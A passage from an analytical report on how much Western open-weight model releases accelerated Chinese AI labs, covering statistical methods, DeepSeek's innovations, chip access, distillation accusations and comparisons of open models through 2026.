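Follow times are more useful for estimating an access gain. OpenAI kept GPT-5 closed, so the follow time shows roughly how long Chinese users would wait for a comparable model without its weights. If OpenAI had published the weights in August 2025, those users could have run a model of that standard eight months before a Chinese lab offered one, less the time to set it up. An average wait of eight months corresponds to a rate of 1.5 a year in the formula for waiting times, somewhat higher than Commey's illustrative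 0.95. This reasoning doesn't apply to the development gain, because nobody knows how much sooner Chinese labs would have built a comparable model of their own with OpenAI's weights.

### How to separate a release's effect from everything else

The simplest test compares how fast a rival's labs improved before and after a release. It fails if anything else that affects their progress changed at the same time, such as chip supply or training methods. Difference-in-differences deals with this by adding a second group of labs that couldn't use the release but experienced the same other changes. The analyst subtracts the second group's change in pace from the first group's.

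This estimate still includes the effect of the news, because labs with the staff and chips to use published weights are also the ones best placed to act on an announcement. To remove that effect, the analyst can repeat the calculation for a closed release, which brings news but no weights, and subtract the result. The invented figures below give each group's progress in ECI points a year.

| Labs | Open release: before, after | Change | Closed release: before, after | Change |
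|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able to use published weights | 12, 18 | 6 | 12, 15 | 3 |
| Unable to use them | 12, 15 | 3 | 12, 14 | 2 |
| Difference | | 3 | | 1 |

The apparent effect is three points a year for the open release and one for the closed release, so the weights themselves contributed two points a year. The labs able to use the weights progressed at 18 points a year and would otherwise have progressed at 16. After a year they are two points ahead of where they would have been, a gain that would have taken 12 × 2/16, or 1.5, months without the weights.

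This reasoning assumes parallel trends, meaning that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the release. Nobody can observe that directly, but an event study gives some indication by calculating the difference between the groups for each month before and after the release. If the difference was already growing before the release, the later difference probably isn't due to the release.

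As another check, the analyst repeats the calculation for placebo dates, on which nobody released anything important. If these dates often produce apparent effects of two points, the original result could easily be chance.

It is harder to find labs that couldn't use the release, because anyone can download published weights. Labs without enough chips to run the model could serve as the comparison group, but they differ from large labs in many other ways, so parallel trends are doubtful. They may also benefit indirectly. If Alibaba improves Qwen by studying Llama and then publishes Qwen, a small lab that never used Llama still gains from Llama's release. The comparison would then subtract part of the effect it was meant to measure.

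The release date can be uncertain too. Because copies of the first Llama leaked, different labs got it at different times. A lab that hears about a release in advance may change its plans before the official date.

### A study of code copying after American policy changes

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) used a design of this kind in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* to study four American policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which funded American chip manufacturing, and the export control announcements of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. Their outcome was the number of forks on GitHub, where programmers share code. A fork is a copy of someone else's project that a programmer makes to work on it.

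They compared weekly forks with those in the week before each event. For projects related to language models, weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 among developers classed as Chinese and by 0.012 among those classed as American. The difference, 0.131, is about one extra fork per project every seven or eight weeks.

The researchers then made the same comparison for projects unrelated to language models and subtracted the result. This matters because China's National Day holiday, from October 1 to 7, filled most of the week before the October 2022 controls. Chinese programmers probably copied less code that week, which would make the following weeks look busy even if the controls had no effect. The subtraction removes this distortion, provided the holiday reduced copying of both kinds of project equally.

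The study's measure of nationality is crude. Jin and colleagues counted forks up to hour 17 of the day as Chinese and later ones as American. If those hours are in Coordinated Universal Time, the usual standard for such records, hour 17 is lunchtime in New York, so forks made during almost all of Europe's working day and the morning on America's east coast would count as Chinese.

Other events also fell close to the policy dates. DeepSeek published V3 on December 26, 2024, less than four weeks after the last set of controls. The release would have attracted Chinese programmers to language-model projects even without the controls, and subtracting other kinds of project wouldn't remove that effect. Jin and colleagues are rightly cautious and call their results "consistent with" a shift towards open models.

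Even a perfect version of this study would not show how much time a release saves. The events it examines are policies rather than model releases, and a programmer can fork a project without building anything from it. The researchers also tracked how many people forked Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1 after their release, and found that Chinese developers took up American open models extensively. That is good evidence of interest, but to estimate time saved, an analyst would need to replace forks with a measure of how capable each lab's models were before and after a release.

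### Why a handful of releases can't give a precise figure

The follow times for closed releases in the table have a standard deviation of about 3.7 months. If follow times for open releases vary as much, a comparison of six closed releases with three open ones has a margin of error of about six months either way, which is larger than most plausible effects of a single release.

A standard formula gives the number of releases of each kind, n, that an analyst would need for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of δ months at the usual 5 percent significance level. If σ is the standard deviation,

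n ≈ 2 × (2.8σ / δ)²

For σ = 3.7 and δ = 2, n is about 54. American companies have published far fewer than 54 leading models, and the older releases are less and less informative about Chinese labs today.

Restricting the comparison to similar models leaves only one open model in the table, Llama 3.1 405B, because no other was level with the best closed ones. Even if Chinese labs had matched it faster than they matched any of the six closed models, that result would occur by chance one time in seven.

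Adding more labs and tests helps less than it seems to. If a study observes twenty labs around one release, a new chip rule or training method in the same month could affect all twenty measurements. Jin and colleagues have the same problem, since they count forks across many projects but have only four policy events to study.

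## Whether Chinese labs would have got there without Western open releases

There have been too few releases for statistics to settle how much Western open models helped Chinese labs. People who debate the question look instead at what the labs could do before Llama, what they took from it, and what else they could have used.

The baseline is a world in which American and European developers published no large language models from February 2023, when Meta released Llama, to July 2024, when it released Llama 3.1. It also excludes the code and detailed papers that came with those models. Chinese labs would still have had older papers and open models, the outputs of closed models, and any weights they published themselves.

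### Why the releases may have mattered a lot

Labs that opened in 2023 had the most to gain from Llama, because they had no models of their own to build on. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Baichuan and 01.AI all started that year. DeepSeek's January 2024 report on its first general language model says the detailed design largely follows Llama's. DeepSeek trained its own weights, using 2 trillion tokens, and 01.AI also trained its own for Yi-34B. But neither company had to search for a design that would survive a long training run, because Meta had already used Llama's to train a 65-billion-parameter model.

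The Center for a New American Security made roughly this argument to NTIA, and the Beijing Academy researchers who reportedly warned Premier Li Qiang about relying on Llama seem to have agreed.

Open releases meant that universities and small firms could get a usable model at once, without training one from scratch. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese and American programmers took up the main open model families at similar rates just after release. Adoption then levelled off among the Americans but kept growing among the Chinese. The researchers also found that, in every size class, the best versions fine-tuned by outsiders repeatedly matched or beat the official releases, with the largest advantage among small models. A team with a few dozen chips could therefore produce one of the best small models available, as long as somebody else had paid for the pre-training.

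Llama also gave programmers a common model to write software for. Kevin Xu, an investor who writes about Chinese technology, sets out the general argument for sharing in *China's Structural Advantage in Open Source AI* (2025), drawing on an interview with the Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica. Stoica thinks the leading American labs do more or less the same work in isolation. Labs that share weights, training libraries and deployment tools can see which problems others have already solved and work on the rest.

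One such tool is vLLM, a free program for running language models. While a model writes, it keeps a record of the earlier tokens in memory. Older programs reserved enough space for the longest possible answer, and most of it stayed empty. vLLM assigns memory in small blocks as the answer grows, so a server can work on more requests at once. Kwon and colleagues say vLLM lets a server produce two to four times as much text. A start-up whose model followed Llama's design could use vLLM with few changes.

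The software argument is weaker than the one about start-ups, because programmers would have written such tools for another model. BLOOM and Meta's OPT-175B had been available since 2022, but both were weak for their size, so fewer people would have improved software for them.

### Chinese models of GPT-3's size

Several Chinese groups had trained very large language models before Llama appeared. The table compares them with GPT-3.

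| Model | Developer | Announced | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion |
| PanGu-α | Huawei and partners | April 2021 | 200 billion |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | October 2021 | 245 billion |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory | December 2021 | 260 billion |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI | August 2022 | 130 billion |

The number of parameters can flatter a model. A common rule of thumb puts the computation for a training run at

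C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3.2 × 10²³ operations. Huawei trained the largest PanGu-α on only about 40 billion, which gives 4.8 × 10²², or 15 percent as much.

GLM-130B is much better evidence. The Tsinghua group trained it on 400 billion tokens, using 3.1 × 10²³ operations, practically the same as GPT-3. The run took about two months on 96 servers with eight Nvidia A100s each. So by the summer of 2022, a Chinese university and its spin-off could train a model on GPT-3's scale. They also published the weights. Huawei had trained PanGu-α on its own Ascend chips, so American processors weren't strictly necessary for a model of that size.

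These models show that the larger Chinese organizations could pre-train without Llama's weights. Chinese labs may still have needed Western publications, since the models followed GPT-3 by 11 to 27 months. The Tsinghua group also split its training across chips with the help of DeepSpeed, free software from Microsoft.

The timing of China's first chatbots supports this. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, Alibaba released its first Tongyi Qianwen model on April 11, 2023, less than seven weeks after Meta announced Llama. That is too little time to copy a design, collect text and train a large model, so Alibaba must have started before Meta's announcement. Baidu had presented its Ernie Bot in March.

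A lab could have learned Llama's main lesson from a DeepMind paper published eleven months before Llama. Meta trained fairly small models on far more text than was usual, which made them strong for their size. DeepMind had explained why this works in the March 2022 paper, which described a model called Chinchilla, and it never published Chinchilla's weights.

EleutherAI defended 01.AI on similar grounds, arguing that everything important in Llama's design was already public. Cottier also expected open weights to have little effect on the most advanced models. Meinhardt and colleagues take a middle position, that many labs started with Llama but China's best models soon stopped relying on American ones.

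### DeepSeek's own methods

DeepSeek started from Llama's design but soon moved away from it. Epoch AI credits the company with two notable inventions, multi-head latent attention (MLA) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

MLA reduces the memory a model needs for its record of earlier tokens by storing a compressed version and reconstructing the necessary parts at each step. DeepSeek reported that its V2 model, from May 2024, used 93 percent less memory for this record than the company's previous large model. The memory saved lets the same chips serve more users or handle longer texts.

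GRPO makes reinforcement learning cheaper. In the usual method, engineers train a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict how well an answer will score. The algorithm rewards answers that do better than the prediction. DeepSeek dropped the second model and compared each answer with other answers to the same question. If rᵢ is the score of answer i, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

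Suppose a model attempts a mathematics problem 16 times and gets it right 4 times, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so the algorithm makes the right ones more likely. If the 16 answers are all right or all wrong, the scores don't differ and the model learns nothing from that problem.

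DeepSeek also changed the mixture-of-experts design by dividing the network into many small experts and making a few of them process every token so that the others could specialize. Mistral had already published a mixture-of-experts model, but Meinhardt and colleagues consider DeepSeek's version particularly effective.

Shao and Graylin attribute architectural work like this to the chip controls, although Epoch AI expects labs with plenty of chips to innovate faster.

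None of these methods came from Llama, which is strong evidence that DeepSeek's lead over other open-model developers was its own work. The methods did build on Western research. GRPO, for instance, modifies an algorithm that OpenAI published in 2017, and DeepSeek needed only the paper to do that. Llama may still have brought the inventions forward by giving DeepSeek a working model sooner. But DeepSeek published all three within about four months of its first report, so its researchers were probably developing them alongside the early models, and delaying those models might have delayed the inventions only a little.

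### Papers and people

A researcher who changes employer can bring a lot of unpublished knowledge, such as which methods a lab tried and gave up. Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and turned down a job at Apple before returning to China, according to Antena 3's *Ce este „Kimi K3”, noul model chinez de inteligență artificială* (2026), which relays a CNN report. As a student at Tsinghua, he had worked under Tang Jie, whose group later built GLM-130B.

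Yang's return to China is unusual. Epoch AI notes that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and suspects that pay is part of the reason. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

China's labs depend more on people who trained at home. Meinhardt and colleagues call this increasingly home-educated group the bedrock of Chinese open-weight development, and credit years of government spending on education and research. Xu cites a MacroPolo count in which 47 percent of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China. He also says that Zhejiang University, where DeepSeek's founder studied, requires researchers to spend time inside companies before promoting them.

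These engineers would have been available even without Llama, so the estimated speedup is smaller for any lab that could hire them. A skilled team can sometimes rebuild a method knowing little more than that it works. An Epoch AI writer heard a rumour that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of its announcement. Small universities couldn't compete for the same people, so going without the published weights would have set them back more.

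### Chips and cheaper training

A Chinese lab could train its own base model only if it had the chips. *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?* (Hampton, 2025) lists several ways Chinese companies got them despite the American controls. They stockpiled chips before the rules took effect, smuggled others in through shell companies and rented more from cloud providers, which the rules at the time allowed. Some purchases were legal. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s, which Nvidia designed for China to comply with the first set of rules.

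Published weights help a lab most when it can't pre-train its own models, so the leaks in the export controls made Llama's weights less important. If the controls had kept out nearly all advanced chips from October 2022, more Chinese companies would have had to continue training Llama instead of pre-training their own models, and its release might have saved them a year or more.

Better methods let labs do more with their chips. Hampton reports 01.AI's claim that it trained Yi-Lightning for $3 million, compared with an estimated $80 million to $100 million for GPT-4, which came out about 19 months earlier. Hampton also cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved every eight to nine months. At that rate, the cost would fall nearly five-fold in 19 months, but 01.AI's figure is 27 to 33 times lower than the estimate for GPT-4. The company may have counted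 only the final run, found better methods than most labs, or trained on the outputs of other models. Since its founder supplied the figure and few details are public, it's impossible to say which.

Open weights wouldn't have helped much where labs were short of chips. Hampton describes a Chinese lab that was developing techniques similar to those in Sora, OpenAI's video generator, at about the time OpenAI showed it. The lab could make videos only a few seconds long because it lacked computing power.

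### The outputs of closed models

Chinese labs may also have learned a lot from closed American models. Anthropic's February 2026 post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic doesn't offer in China. Anthropic says the three labs used the exchanges to improve their own models, and that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American ones.

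Anthropic attributes over 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. At Epoch AI's rough figure of 10,000 tokens per exchange, that would be about 130 billion tokens for MiniMax, 34 billion for Moonshot and 1.5 billion for DeepSeek. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens of R1's output to train the six small models distilled from R1, so the amount it allegedly took from Claude was modest by comparison. The token count could understate the value of that material, because DeepSeek reportedly used some of the exchanges to have Claude grade answers, and even a short grade can be valuable. MiniMax's total is large enough to have made a real difference to post-training.

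The accused companies have said little in reply. CNN asked all three for comment, but its report on the claims, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026), included no response from them. DeepSeek also hadn't publicly responded to a similar accusation that OpenAI had sent to Congress earlier that month.

After releasing Kimi K3 in July, Moonshot denied a claim by Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, that it had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reported the claim, and Antena 3 reported the denial. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable 5 had become public only on July 1. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes him and reports that several AI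 experts found the accusation poorly supported.

Xian is right that Moonshot can't have pre-trained K3 on Fable 5's outputs in two weeks. But the dates don't rule out some late fine-tuning on Fable 5, or earlier training on older Claude models, which Anthropic had alleged in February.

More accusations followed in September. Anthropic said that Moonshot had secretly sent nearly 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and probably trained on the answers. It accused DeepSeek and the electronics company Xiaomi of similar practices. NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* (2026) reports that Moonshot declined to comment and the other two didn't respond. At the end of the month, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. China's Commerce Ministry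 had already rejected such accusations in July and called distillation a common practice in both countries, according to CSET's translation of its statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

Outsiders can't check most of this. The main evidence is in the logs of the American companies, which compete with the labs they accuse. Anthropic also presents its findings as a reason to keep the export controls, which it has long supported. Some people have instead compared the words that different models overuse. From this comparison, DeepSeek seems to have switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. A writer at Epoch AI isn't sure how much weight to give this, partly because he has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

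If the accusations are even partly true, they lower the estimate of how much open weights helped Chinese labs. A lab that could learn from Claude or ChatGPT would have had a strong model to learn from even without Llama, and usually a better one. But a lab that relied on closed models was still relying on American work, so Chinese labs could have managed without Llama and still have depended on American models.

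### Countries that had the same weights

Anyone in Paris, Tokyo, Bangalore or Abu Dhabi could download Llama as easily as someone in Beijing. If published weights were enough to produce a leading lab, there should be many of them.

By December 2025 there were very few. In the ranking of open models that Meinhardt and colleagues took from Chatbot Arena, Mistral was the only developer outside China and the United States in the top 25. Its Mistral Large 3 scored 1,429 there, compared with 1,442 for Z.ai's GLM-4.6, the highest-placed model. Under the usual formula for such ratings, users would prefer the Chinese model in a direct comparison with probability

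1 / (1 + 10^(−13/400)) ≈ 0.52

The model from Mistral, Europe's best lab, almost tied with the Chinese leaders in users' votes. It was well behind on the harder tests in the Artificial Analysis index, scoring 40, compared with 56 for GLM-4.6 and 66 for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking.

The Gulf states had money and chips as well as the weights. In September 2023 a government research institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, which it had trained from scratch. The model was briefly among the best open models in the world, but two years later no Gulf model appeared in the top 25. Researchers in Tokyo continued training Llama 2 on Japanese text, and the Indian start-up Sarvam AI built a model on Mistral's weights. These projects resemble the Chinese adaptations of Llama from April 2023, but neither Japan nor India had produced a model to rival Qwen or DeepSeek. Singapore's national AI programme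 has since chosen to build on Alibaba's Qwen3.

A release therefore isn't sufficient. China had something the others lacked, most likely many trained engineers and companies willing to pay for big training runs. Chinese labs also had less foreign competition at home. A business in Tokyo could subscribe to ChatGPT, but OpenAI chose not to offer it in China, as Xu points out, and most other American developers of closed models made the same choice.

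The comparison doesn't show that the release was unnecessary. Suppose a lab needs engineers, chips and a working design before it can start. A free design wouldn't help a country with no spare chips. It might save a country with engineers and chips ten months, or no time at all if its engineers would have settled on a design by the time the chips arrived. Either way, only the second country would have a leading lab. To find out whether the release saved time, an analyst would need a country like China that couldn't download Llama, and there isn't one.

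### An estimate for three groups

We estimated the ranges below from the evidence, and no source gives them. We also judge that each has about an 80 percent chance of containing the true figure. The ranges cover only the releases from February 2023 to July 2024.

For start-ups founded in 2023, the question is how much sooner they had a competitive model that they had trained themselves, such as Yi-34B. If w is the number of months of work that Western releases saved and p is the share of that work that would have held up the project, then

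gain = p × w

Cottier guessed that published training settings saved EleutherAI one month on GPT-NeoX-20B and that published code would have saved it two months. These guesses suggest a w of about 3 months. Experienced engineers working full-time might have saved only one month, while a new team might have saved six if it would otherwise have chosen an unstable design and lost a long training run.

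Some of that work would not have caused any delay. By the rule of thumb for computation, training Yi-34B on 3.1 trillion tokens took about 6.3 × 10²³ operations. On 1,024 chips, each performing 125 trillion operations a second (an assumed but realistic rate), that would take 57 days. 01.AI was eight months old when it released the model, so it spent most of its time on other things, including collecting text and obtaining chips. Engineers could have tested designs during that time. A value of p between 0.5 and 1 seems reasonable.

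The middle values give 0.75 × 3, or a little over 2 months. The low values give half a month, and the high values give 6 months. If Meta had published Llama's paper but withheld its weights and code, start-ups would still have had the training settings, and the middle estimate would fall to 1.5 months.

For the leading labs, the milestone is matching GPT-4, which DeepSeek-V2 was the first Chinese model to do, in May 2024. DeepSeek was itself a start-up founded in 2023, so it may have gained about two months on its first model. How much of that gain lasted until V2 depends on what limited V2's development. If the company was waiting for chips, none of the gain lasted, but if it was short of engineering time, perhaps half did. Keeping a quarter of the 2.25 months, midway between those two cases, gives a gain of about half a month. Keeping half of the six-month upper figure gives 3 months.

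The estimate for an established company such as Alibaba is similar. Cottier thought published code would have saved Meta about two weeks on OPT-175B, and Alibaba is closer to Meta than to EleutherAI in staff and experience. A much longer delay at the frontier is also unlikely because DeepSeek had domestic rivals. Hampton writes that top Chinese developers reached GPT-4's level by mid-2024, so another lab might have reached that level soon after May if DeepSeek had been late.

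Universities and military users mostly wanted to run a model, so the relevant figure for them is the access gain. They had access to a version of Llama adapted to Chinese by April 2023. Baichuan published its first 13-billion-parameter model that July, and it did much better in Chinese than the adapted Llama of the same size. But Baichuan was a start-up that had also followed Llama's design. Without Llama, its model might have come out two months later, in September, which would make the access gain 5 months.

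The gain from Llama was zero for anyone who could manage with ChatGLM-6B, a small model that Zhipu AI and Tsinghua published in March 2023. It was largest for users who needed the quality of Llama's 65-billion-parameter version and had the hardware to run it. Their substitute was Yi-34B, released in November 2023. If Yi-34B had been released six months later, they would have waited until May 2024, 13 months longer than they did.

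| Group | What the estimate measures | Range | Most likely | Evidence that would move it most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading labs | Development gain for a model level with GPT-4 | 0 to 3 months | Half a month | What held up DeepSeek-V2: chips or engineering |
| Start-ups founded in 2023 | Development gain for a first competitive model | Half a month to 6 months | 2 months | Dates on which each start-up had its chips, text and design ready |
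| Universities and military users | Access gain for a usable Chinese-language model | 0 to 13 months | 5 months | Whether ChatGLM-6B could have done the same jobs |

The range for leading labs assumes that they trained their main models from scratch. If a test of the weights linked one of those models to Llama, that would suggest the lab had skipped much of its pre-training, and the estimate would rise well above 3 months. Without such a finding, the best source of evidence is DeepSeek's own records. An engineer who knew whether DeepSeek had to wait for chips to train V2 could narrow the range more than comparing more release dates would.

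For the start-ups, a project calendar would give p directly. If 01.AI had its chips and training text by June 2023 and was still testing designs in August, nearly all the design time that Llama saved would have shortened the project. If the design was ready before the chips and text, almost none of it would have.

The estimate for universities and military users is the easiest to improve, since it depends on whether an earlier Chinese model was good enough. ChatBIT's developers, for example, could fine-tune ChatGLM-6B on the same 100,000 dialogue records and compare the result with ChatBIT. Outsiders don't have those records, but they could run the same kind of comparison on medical or legal questions, because the weights of ChatGLM-6B and the Llama model that ChatBIT adapted are both public.

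## How the gain shrinks when the rival's own open models lead

Llama could save Chinese users time only until a Chinese model did the same jobs as well, and the same limit applies to every later release. If R is the release date and S is the date on which the rival has an equally good model working, then

access gain ≤ S − R

and if S comes before R, the gain is zero. The equally good model can come from any source, including the rival's own training, another country's release or a theft. The gain usually falls short of the limit because the released model also takes time to set up.

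For American releases, this limit has fallen to zero. A Chinese user could gain at most about five months from Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, because DeepSeek-V3 matched it that December. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, offered no gain in general ability, because DeepSeek-R1 was about as good and had been available for seven months.

The limit applies only to the access gain. A lab can learn from a model weaker than its own, so the development gain can still be positive.

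Commey treats a rival that already has a substitute separately from the waiting-time model. Publishing the weights doesn't change what such a state can do, so the choice between publishing with safeguards and keeping control of the model depends on everyone else:

advantage of publishing = (Δb + Δh − Δm) / ρ − ΔI

Here Δh is the harm that defenders prevent each year because they have the model, and Δm is the yearly cost of additional misuse by people who had no substitute. Δb is the other yearly benefits, and ΔI is the one-time cost of being unable to recall the weights. Dividing by the discount rate ρ gives the present value of a yearly amount that continues indefinitely.

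Suppose the rival state gains nothing from the release and, with invented values, that Δb and Δh add up to 5, Δm is 3 and ΔI is 4. At Commey's illustrative ρ of 0.35, the advantage of publishing is 2/0.35 − 4, or about 1.7, so publishing is better. If Δm, the yearly harm from misuse, were 4, the advantage would be about −1.1 and the developer should keep control, even though the rival state still gains nothing.

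All of this holds only if the substitute is adequate for the task. A model may be good enough to find software vulnerabilities, as Commey points out, but not to carry out an intrusion unaided.

### When the lead changed hands

American developers lost the lead in open models twice. The Chinese model Yi-34B topped a leaderboard in November 2023, four months after Meta published Llama 2. Meta regained the lead in July 2024 with Llama 3.1 405B, and no Chinese model came within about a point of it on the ECI until DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-R1 took the lead in January 2025, and Chinese models appear to have led since then.

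The table compares leading open models at five dates. The rows use different tests, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Date | Measure | American | Chinese | European |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | MMLU, 7-billion-parameter models only | Llama 2, 45.7 | Baichuan 2, 54.2 | – |
| July 2024 | ECI | Llama 3.1 405B, level with the best closed models | More than a point behind | – |
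| August 2025 | ECI | gpt-oss-120b, about 140 at most | DeepSeek-R1 (May update), about 141 at least | – |
| December 2025 | Chatbot Arena | Below 22 Chinese models | GLM-4.6, 1,442 | Mistral Large 3, 1,429 |
| October 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | Muse Spark Open, 39 | GLM 5.3, 45 | Mistral Large 4, 38 (weights not yet published) |

Even scores on the same index can mislead when they come from different months. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) gave Meta's first Muse Spark model 52 points in April, but Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) listed the same model at 43 in July, probably because Artificial Analysis had revised the index. The July page listed GLM-5.2 at 51, and its successor, GLM 5.3, scored 45 in October. An analyst who compared those two scores would wrongly conclude that Chinese models had got worse.

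The American position in open models was much weaker before October 2026. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, counts more than 20 Chinese open-weight models that would be better than the best Western one if two recent American models, Muse Spark Open and the start-up Reflection's Beam, were excluded. He thinks these two models cut the gap between the best American and Chinese open models roughly in half.

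### gpt-oss in August 2025

The ECI figures for gpt-oss-120b in the table come from comparisons with other models. R1 scored about 139 and counted as comparable to gpt-oss-120b, so gpt-oss-120b can't have scored much above 140. DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 came within a point of OpenAI's o1, which scored about 142. A Chinese lab that could run the updated R1 therefore had a model at least as good as gpt-oss-120b a little over two months before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b.

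Many users could not run R1. DeepSeek's instructions are for 16 Nvidia H800s, whereas gpt-oss-120b runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory and the smaller gpt-oss model needs only 16 gigabytes, according to OpenAI's figures in Commey. For a university with one 80-gigabyte chip, the relevant Chinese substitute for gpt-oss was a smaller model. DeepSeek had already published a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, which fits on that chip because it takes up 64 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

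The access gain for that university depends on how gpt-oss-120b compares with the distilled student and with Alibaba's models of similar size. If gpt-oss-120b was clearly better at the university's work, the gain lasted from August 2025 until a Chinese developer published an equally good model of that size. An analyst who compared only the two countries' best models would have missed any such gain.

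Few researchers seem to have needed gpt-oss. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* reports that in the first half of 2026, gpt-oss appeared in 0.7 percent of research papers that used a single family of language models, compared with 22.0 percent for Alibaba's Qwen. The count covers researchers everywhere, so it gives only a rough idea of demand in China.

### Muse Spark Open in October 2026

The claim in the title of Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) covers only American models. The Indian Express reported that the Chinese models Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 and Qwen3.8 all scored higher than Muse Spark Open on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests how well AI agents complete coding tasks through a command line. Aleinikov's *Muse Spark Open vs GLM 5.3 vs Kimi K3* (2026) gives Muse Spark Open a score of 39 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 44 for K3.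 Lambert puts Muse Spark Open somewhere above GLM 5.2, near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

Meta had released the same model in closed form earlier. The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as Muse Spark 1.2, and Lambert thinks Meta's additional safety training lowered the open version's score on the index by only about a point. The Decoder's *The company that made open weights mainstream now competes on discounts* reports that when Meta launched the closed version, it also tested K3 but left it out of the published results. K3 scored well above the closed version on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

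Moonshot published K3's weights on July 27, 80 days before Muse Spark Open came out. Muse Spark Open therefore gives a Chinese lab that can run K3 no access gain on tasks that K3 does at least as well, which probably include most programming.

Hardware again affects the comparison. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for K3, while two Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes of memory each can hold Muse Spark Open. A Chinese user with a small server would have to compare Muse Spark Open with Chinese models that fit on the same machine. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a reasonable first comparison because the two models have about the same index score.

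Muse Spark Open is also cheaper to run. Aleinikov puts its cost at $0.84 per task, compared with $2 for each of the two Chinese models. A ministry that wants an assistant for every civil servant might care more about this saving than about five points on an index. But Chinese users already had cheap models. Commey cites UK AISI estimates that a long run on a simulated computer network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at advertised prices.

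Meta's licence is unlikely to change the estimate much. By Lambert's account, companies must display "Built with Muse" on products that use the model, and those with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate agreement. The terms also cover the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether a lab may legally train another model on them. However, the licence allows internal research, and Lambert expects Meta to pursue only egregious violations. A Chinese lab can therefore study the model, and it runs little risk if it trains on the outputs in private.

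### What a lower-scoring model can still offer

Chinese researchers still use foreign open models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* estimates that among 2026 papers that used a single model family, 37.1 percent of those with Chinese institutional affiliations used a Chinese open model and 15.0 percent used another open model. Some of the foreign use may be habit, but a lower-scoring model can be useful in several ways that an analyst can test.

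Meta may have trained Muse Spark Open with a method that Chinese labs haven't tried. The weights wouldn't reveal it, so an analyst has to look through Meta's papers for methods that no Chinese lab has described. To find out what such a method is worth, engineers can train two small models, one with the method and one without, and compare the computation each needs to reach the same score. Suppose the method saves 10 percent. For a lab whose effective compute grows six-fold a year, the formula for converting savings into months gives

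12 × ln(1/0.9) / ln(6) ≈ 0.7 months

or about three weeks. The saving may not hold for a large model, so the engineers should repeat the comparison at two or three sizes.

An American developer can also lead among small models while trailing among large ones. In August 2026, Fortune reported, Meta published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from its closed Muse Spark. To test whether such a model adds anything, an analyst can group models by the memory they need and check whether any Chinese model in the same group already scores as well. Popularity is poor evidence of this, because Lambert finds that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese ones of the same size and performance, even though the Chinese models are usually released first.

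A model can be stronger in one field than its overall score suggests. scaling01 ranks K3 with Claude Fable 5 at writing kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. But on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. Muse Spark may have strengths of its own, since *Meta Sparks A Price War* describes version 1.1 as strong at using software tools but roughly second-tier overall.

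The best test is to compare the American model with every leading Chinese one, field by field, on unpublished questions. The analyst should then repeat the comparison in any field where the American model wins, because with 20 fields and the usual 5 percent significance level, two equally good models would differ significantly in one field on average by chance.

Code released with the model can help a lab that never uses the weights. PyTorch describes kernels for running Muse Spark Open and software for fine-tuning it and training it with reinforcement learning. Meta claims that the kernels run 1.03 to 3.95 times as fast as before, but the whole system sped up by only 3 percent on one AMD chip, according to Mint. The 3 percent is the relevant figure, and even if a lab with six-fold yearly growth got that improvement in all its work, it would gain about six days. A lab should measure the effect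 on its own model and chips, because kernels for Nvidia and AMD hardware may need a lot of work before they run on Huawei's. It could also use K3 to write the kernels.

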